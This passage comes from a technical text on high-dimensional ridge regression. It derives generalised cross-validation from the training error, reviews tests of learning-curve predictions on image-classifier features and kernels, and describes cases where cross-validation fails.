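At this order, the probability of a large error does not depend on the size of the excess. With a ridge penalty, the probability is at most exp(−cn²) for some positive c, because 1/(s + λ) stays bounded and the error can change only if the whole spectrum shifts. The lower bound on the probability of large errors holds for any method that fits all the labels exactly, because such a method must also fit the label noise.

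The upper-tail results hold for Gaussian entries and for other entries with light tails, a bounded density and some probability mass near zero. They matter in practice mostly near the threshold. With n = 100 and γ = 2, the leading term is about e^(−230), which is negligible, while at p = 102 the slow power law applies.

Discrete features create a different gap between typical and average errors. Two ±1 features agree on all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and when they do, the data cannot determine their weights separately. Mourtada shows that, because this can happen, the worst-case average error over all β is infinite for every estimator. The limiting curve is unaffected because such training sets become vanishingly rare as n grows.

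## Can the curve be predicted for real data and real networks?

The general formula for the test error depends on the population covariance Σ, the true weights β and the noise variance σ², which are all unknown for real data. The sample covariance is a poor estimate of Σ when p is comparable with n. Researchers either estimate the test error from the training data, without recovering Σ or β, or measure Σ and the target on a large data set and use the formula to predict the error of a model trained on part of it.

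### From training error to test error

Let K be the n by n matrix XXᵀ/n. Ridge regression predicts K(K + λI)⁻¹y on the training inputs, so its residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y. The training error is therefore

E = (λ²/n) ‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖²

The lecture slides by Pedregosa, Paquette and colleagues, in *Random Matrix Theory for Machine Learning*, start from the same expression for random features. Putting in y = Xβ + ε and averaging over the noise gives

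E = λ² βᵀΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²β + (σ²λ²/n) Tr(K + λI)⁻²

Both terms contain derivatives with respect to λ of quantities with known limits. The matrix Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻² is the derivative of λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, whose deterministic equivalent is κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where κ is the effective ridge. The trace, divided by n, is minus the derivative of the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of K, and that average tends to 1/κ. Since dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − v),

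E = [λ²/(1 − v)] Σₖ ηₖβₖ²/(κ + ηₖ)² + λ²σ²/[κ²(1 − v)]

Multiplying by (κ/λ)² turns the first term into the bias from the general error formula. The second becomes σ²/(1 − v), which is the variance σ²v/(1 − v) plus σ². So

training error = (λ/κ)² × total test error

This extends the isotropic relation, in which κ/λ was 1 + γm, to every Σ and β. The ratio depends on the data only through κ, which the eigenvalues of K reveal. Replacing 1/κ by the average of 1/(s + λ) makes the factors of λ cancel and leaves an estimate of the total test error:

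GCV(λ) = (1/n)‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖² / [(1/n)Tr(K + λI)⁻¹]²

This is generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, before the random matrix derivation. It equals the training error divided by the square of one minus the average leverage. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses each sample's own leverage instead, and the two estimates are close when the leverages are nearly equal.

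The isotropic example with γ = 1, λ = 0.2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1 provides a check. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives averages of 1.79 for 1/(s + λ), 5.46 for 1/(s + λ)² and 0.70 for s/(s + λ)². The training error is 0.2² × (5 × 0.70 + 5.46), or about 0.36. The estimate of κ is 1/1.79 = 0.558, so the correction factor is (0.558/0.2)² = 7.79. The estimated total test error is therefore 2.79, which matches the general formula.

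The test error can still be estimated when the training error is zero. At λ = 0 and γ = 2, the interpolator fits every label, so dividing the training error by its correction gives 0/0. The form above avoids this because λ has already cancelled. Its numerator tends to 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 and its denominator to 1, so the estimate tends to 4.5, which equals the interpolator's excess error of 3.5 plus the noise variance of 1.

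### Choosing the penalty by the estimate

Choosing λ requires an estimate of the test error that is accurate for all candidate penalties at once. If the estimate is never off by more than a, the penalty that minimises it has a test error at most 2a above the lowest among the candidates. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* proves that a is of order 1/√n over any fixed range of positive penalties.

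The theorem in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) covers zero and some negative penalties and allows targets that are not exactly linear. It requires γ to differ from 1 and the variance of the nonlinear part to vanish as n grows. An earlier result by Patil and colleagues allows a nonlinear part that does not vanish, but requires the labels to have more than four finite moments. In simulations with 100 samples and 10 to 4,000 features, ridge regression tuned by GCV did about as well as ridge with the best penalty and considerably better than the Lasso. The true weights were all equal, which favours ridge.

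### Tests on features from image classifiers

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on features from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. Each feature is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight, as in the linear approximation of a neural network. Some networks had random weights, and others were pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Wei and colleagues ran ridge regression on these features for five image data sets, over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties.

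More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The agreement was nearly perfect when nλ was large and slightly worse when it was small. The table shows how well the true test error correlates, across sample sizes and penalties, with the estimate and with a measure from norm-based theory, the length of the fitted weights divided by √n. The last two columns give the exponent a in n^(−a), the rate at which the error of optimally tuned ridge falls.

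| Data and network | Correlation, GCV | Correlation, weight length | Measured exponent | GCV exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 0.996 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

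The correlation between weight length and test error has the wrong sign because the fitted weights keep growing as samples are added, even while the test error falls. Wei and colleagues also tried the formula for a β with no preferred direction, and fitted its signal strength and noise level to the measured errors. The correlations between its predictions and those errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, so real targets have preferred directions.

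The estimator does not need to separate signal from noise, because label noise has the same effect as one extra input feature with a tiny variance and a huge true weight that the fit never learns. A noisy problem is therefore indistinguishable from a noiseless one with a more complicated target, and Wei and colleagues treat their data as noiseless.

The same approach also measures the two exponents in the power-law theory, where the eigenvalues fall like k^(−α) and the signal variance beyond direction k falls like k^(−δ). Without a penalty, the average of 1/s over the eigenvalues s of K grows like n^α, which gives α. The quantity yᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y grows like κ^(−(1−δ/α)) as κ shrinks, which gives δ. For CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 with random weights has α = 1.48 and δ = 0.016, and the pretrained one has α = 1.26 and δ = 0.128. The theory predicts that the noiseless error falls like n^(−δ) here,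 and the measured exponents are 0.014 for the random network and 0.124 for the pretrained one.

Pretraining made the eigenvalues decay more slowly, which on its own would make learning harder, but it also moved much more of the target into the directions with large eigenvalues. If these power laws continued, a thousand times as much data would cut the squared error by about 9% for the random network and 58% for the pretrained one.

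*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) extends the theory of pretrained features by deriving the limiting error of ridge regression on a representation learned in pretraining. The part of the target that the representation leaves out adds noise to the fit. If it correlates with the retained features, it also shifts the weights the fit converges to.

### Predicting the whole curve

GCV estimates the error only at sample sizes for which data are already available. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, computed whole curves by treating a data set of 70,000 images as the entire population. They used its feature covariance as Σ and the average product of labels and features as Σβ. They proved that the predicted curve is the same for any choice of true weights β that reproduces all the labels.

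For ridge regression, the predictions closely matched the measured squared errors. In one test, the task was to separate odd from even MNIST handwritten digits using raw pixels, 1,953 random features or a fixed set of wavelet filters, and the theory predicted the position of the double-descent peak. Another test used features from a three-layer network trained to tell clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. As that network trained, the rank of its 2,352 features fell to 380, which moved the interpolation threshold from 2,352 samples to 380. The predicted curves followed the measured ones for features taken at several stages of training.

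The predictions become less accurate once n approaches the size of the full data set. The theory assumes that some linear rule fits every label, so the predicted test error falls to zero with enough samples, but the real error does not. The predictions also fail when test error is measured as the share of wrong labels instead of the squared error, and for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Logistic regression did match the theory on photograph-like images from a generative network, labelled by another network. On the real photographs, the distribution of scores had different tails from those the Gaussian theory predicts.

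Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, start from the covariance of the raw pixels, which avoids computing the feature covariance. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product. For Gaussian inputs, the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are approximately products, over the input's principal components, of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The eigenvalue of a product of degree ℓ is a constant set by the kernel and ℓ, times the variance of each component raised to its degree in the product.

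For a Gaussian kernel of width w, the constant is proportional to w^(−2ℓ). At w = 4, a linear function of a component with variance 1 has a relative eigenvalue of 1/16. A quadratic function of the same component and a linear function of a component with variance 1/16 both have a relative eigenvalue of 1/256. The theory therefore predicts that kernel regression needs about the same sample size to learn either of these two functions.

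Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limits, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel. They also test it on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They use 80,000 labelled samples to break the target into polynomials, and the same measurement can be used for every kernel.

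The predicted curves closely follow the measured ones for polynomial targets and for real tasks, such as distinguishing vehicles from animals or even house numbers from odd ones. On ImageNet, the theory also predicts how many samples each polynomial target needs to reach a squared error of 0.5, including the constant factors. Karkada and colleagues show the agreement in plots but do not report an overall error value. An isotropic Gaussian model of the same data gives clearly wrong curves.

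The approximation fails for three reasons:

- If the kernel is too narrow, high-degree polynomials are no longer much weaker than low-degree ones, and both the eigenvalues and the directions come out wrong.
- If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, their lengths differ too much. The theory uses only the kernel's values on a sphere. This matters for kernels with a cusp, such as the Laplace kernel, which needs an effective dimension, (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) for the pixel covariance Σ, of about 20. The smooth Gaussian kernel copes with fewer. For the Laplace kernel and the kernels of wide ReLU networks, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the pixel directions and rescaled every image to unit length.
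- If the inputs are far from Gaussian, the polynomials are no longer uncorrelated. Agreement worsens from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and is worst on a table of mushroom attributes.

The third cause explains why MNIST is easy for Loureiro and colleagues but hard for Karkada and colleagues. Loureiro and colleagues measure the covariance of the features directly, while Karkada and colleagues infer it from the pixels by assuming the pixels are Gaussian, which is a much stronger assumption.

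### When cross-validation gives the wrong answer

GCV is least reliable without a penalty. Wei and colleagues bound its error by roughly 1/(λ√n), which gives no guarantee as the penalty λ goes to zero. Atanasov and colleagues warn that when the number of features is unlimited, it is unclear whether the limits of zero penalty and many features can be exchanged.

GCV can fail completely when the inputs are low-dimensional. In the earlier example of n random points on a circle with pure-noise labels, the interpolator's total test error stays at about 5σ²/3, while the GCV estimate grows roughly like n/(ln n)². The inverse kernel matrix has entries of about one over the gap between neighbouring points. GCV's numerator averages the squares of these entries, whereas its denominator squares an average, so the narrowest gap, about 1/n² wide, dominates the numerator and inflates the estimate. Leave-one-out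 cross-validation gives the right answer because it uses each point's own leverage.

GCV can fail when samples are dependent, even with a penalty. Suppose every sample in the isotropic example appears twice. The fit, its training error of 0.36 and its test error of 2.79 do not change, but the average leverage halves from 0.64 to 0.32. GCV then estimates a test error of 0.78, which is below the noise variance.

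In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) solve ridge regression for samples with arbitrary correlations and show that GCV fails in general. They derive a corrected estimator that works when the label noise has the same correlations as the inputs, but it requires knowing those correlations. For time series, they calculate how much the error on test points close in time to the training data understates the long-run error.

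GCV also fails when the test data are distributed differently from the training data, because it is computed from the training data alone. If the test inputs in the isotropic example have twice the variance of the training inputs, the excess error doubles from 1.79 to 3.58 and the total becomes 4.58, but the estimate stays at 2.79. Unlabelled test inputs would be enough to detect this change in covariance, but not a change in β.

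### Networks that learn their features

All these predictions concern ridge regression on fixed features. In the study by Wei and colleagues, training the whole pretrained network gave a classification error of 15.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.0% for regression on the derivative features and 33.9% for regression on the last layer's outputs. On Food-101 the errors were 15.3%, 21.3% and 33.7%. Regression on the derivative features therefore achieves much of what full training does, but its errors are still higher.

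GCV can give a meaningless result when applied to features that a network has learned from the same labels. Suppose training has produced, for example by memorisation, a strong feature that equals the label on every training input. Ridge regression then fits all the labels with that feature alone, the average leverage is about 1/n, and the estimated test error is close to zero, even if the labels are pure noise. Loureiro and colleagues used trained features successfully, but they trained them on all 70,000 images, and the theory then described how the last layer learns from n of those images.

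Karkada and colleagues tested whether their eigenvalues also predict how networks that learn features train. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on one polynomial target at a time, with fresh samples at every step, and recorded the time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1. The eigenvalues predicted the order in which the networks learned the polynomials, for both Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-5m images. In the fixed-feature theory, the time to learn a direction with eigenvalue η is proportional to 1/η. In these networks it was proportional to 1/√η, so a hundredfold smaller eigenvalue meant about ten times as much training instead of a hundred times. When they scaled the networks so that the features barely changed, they recovered the 1/η rule.

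The earlier result for two-layer linear networks with tiny starting weights also gives a learning time that scales as 1/√η, because the learning time depends on a correlation that equals √η for a target of variance one along a feature of variance η. The match is suggestive, but it does not explain the experimental result, because the networks in the experiment have activation functions and another layer.
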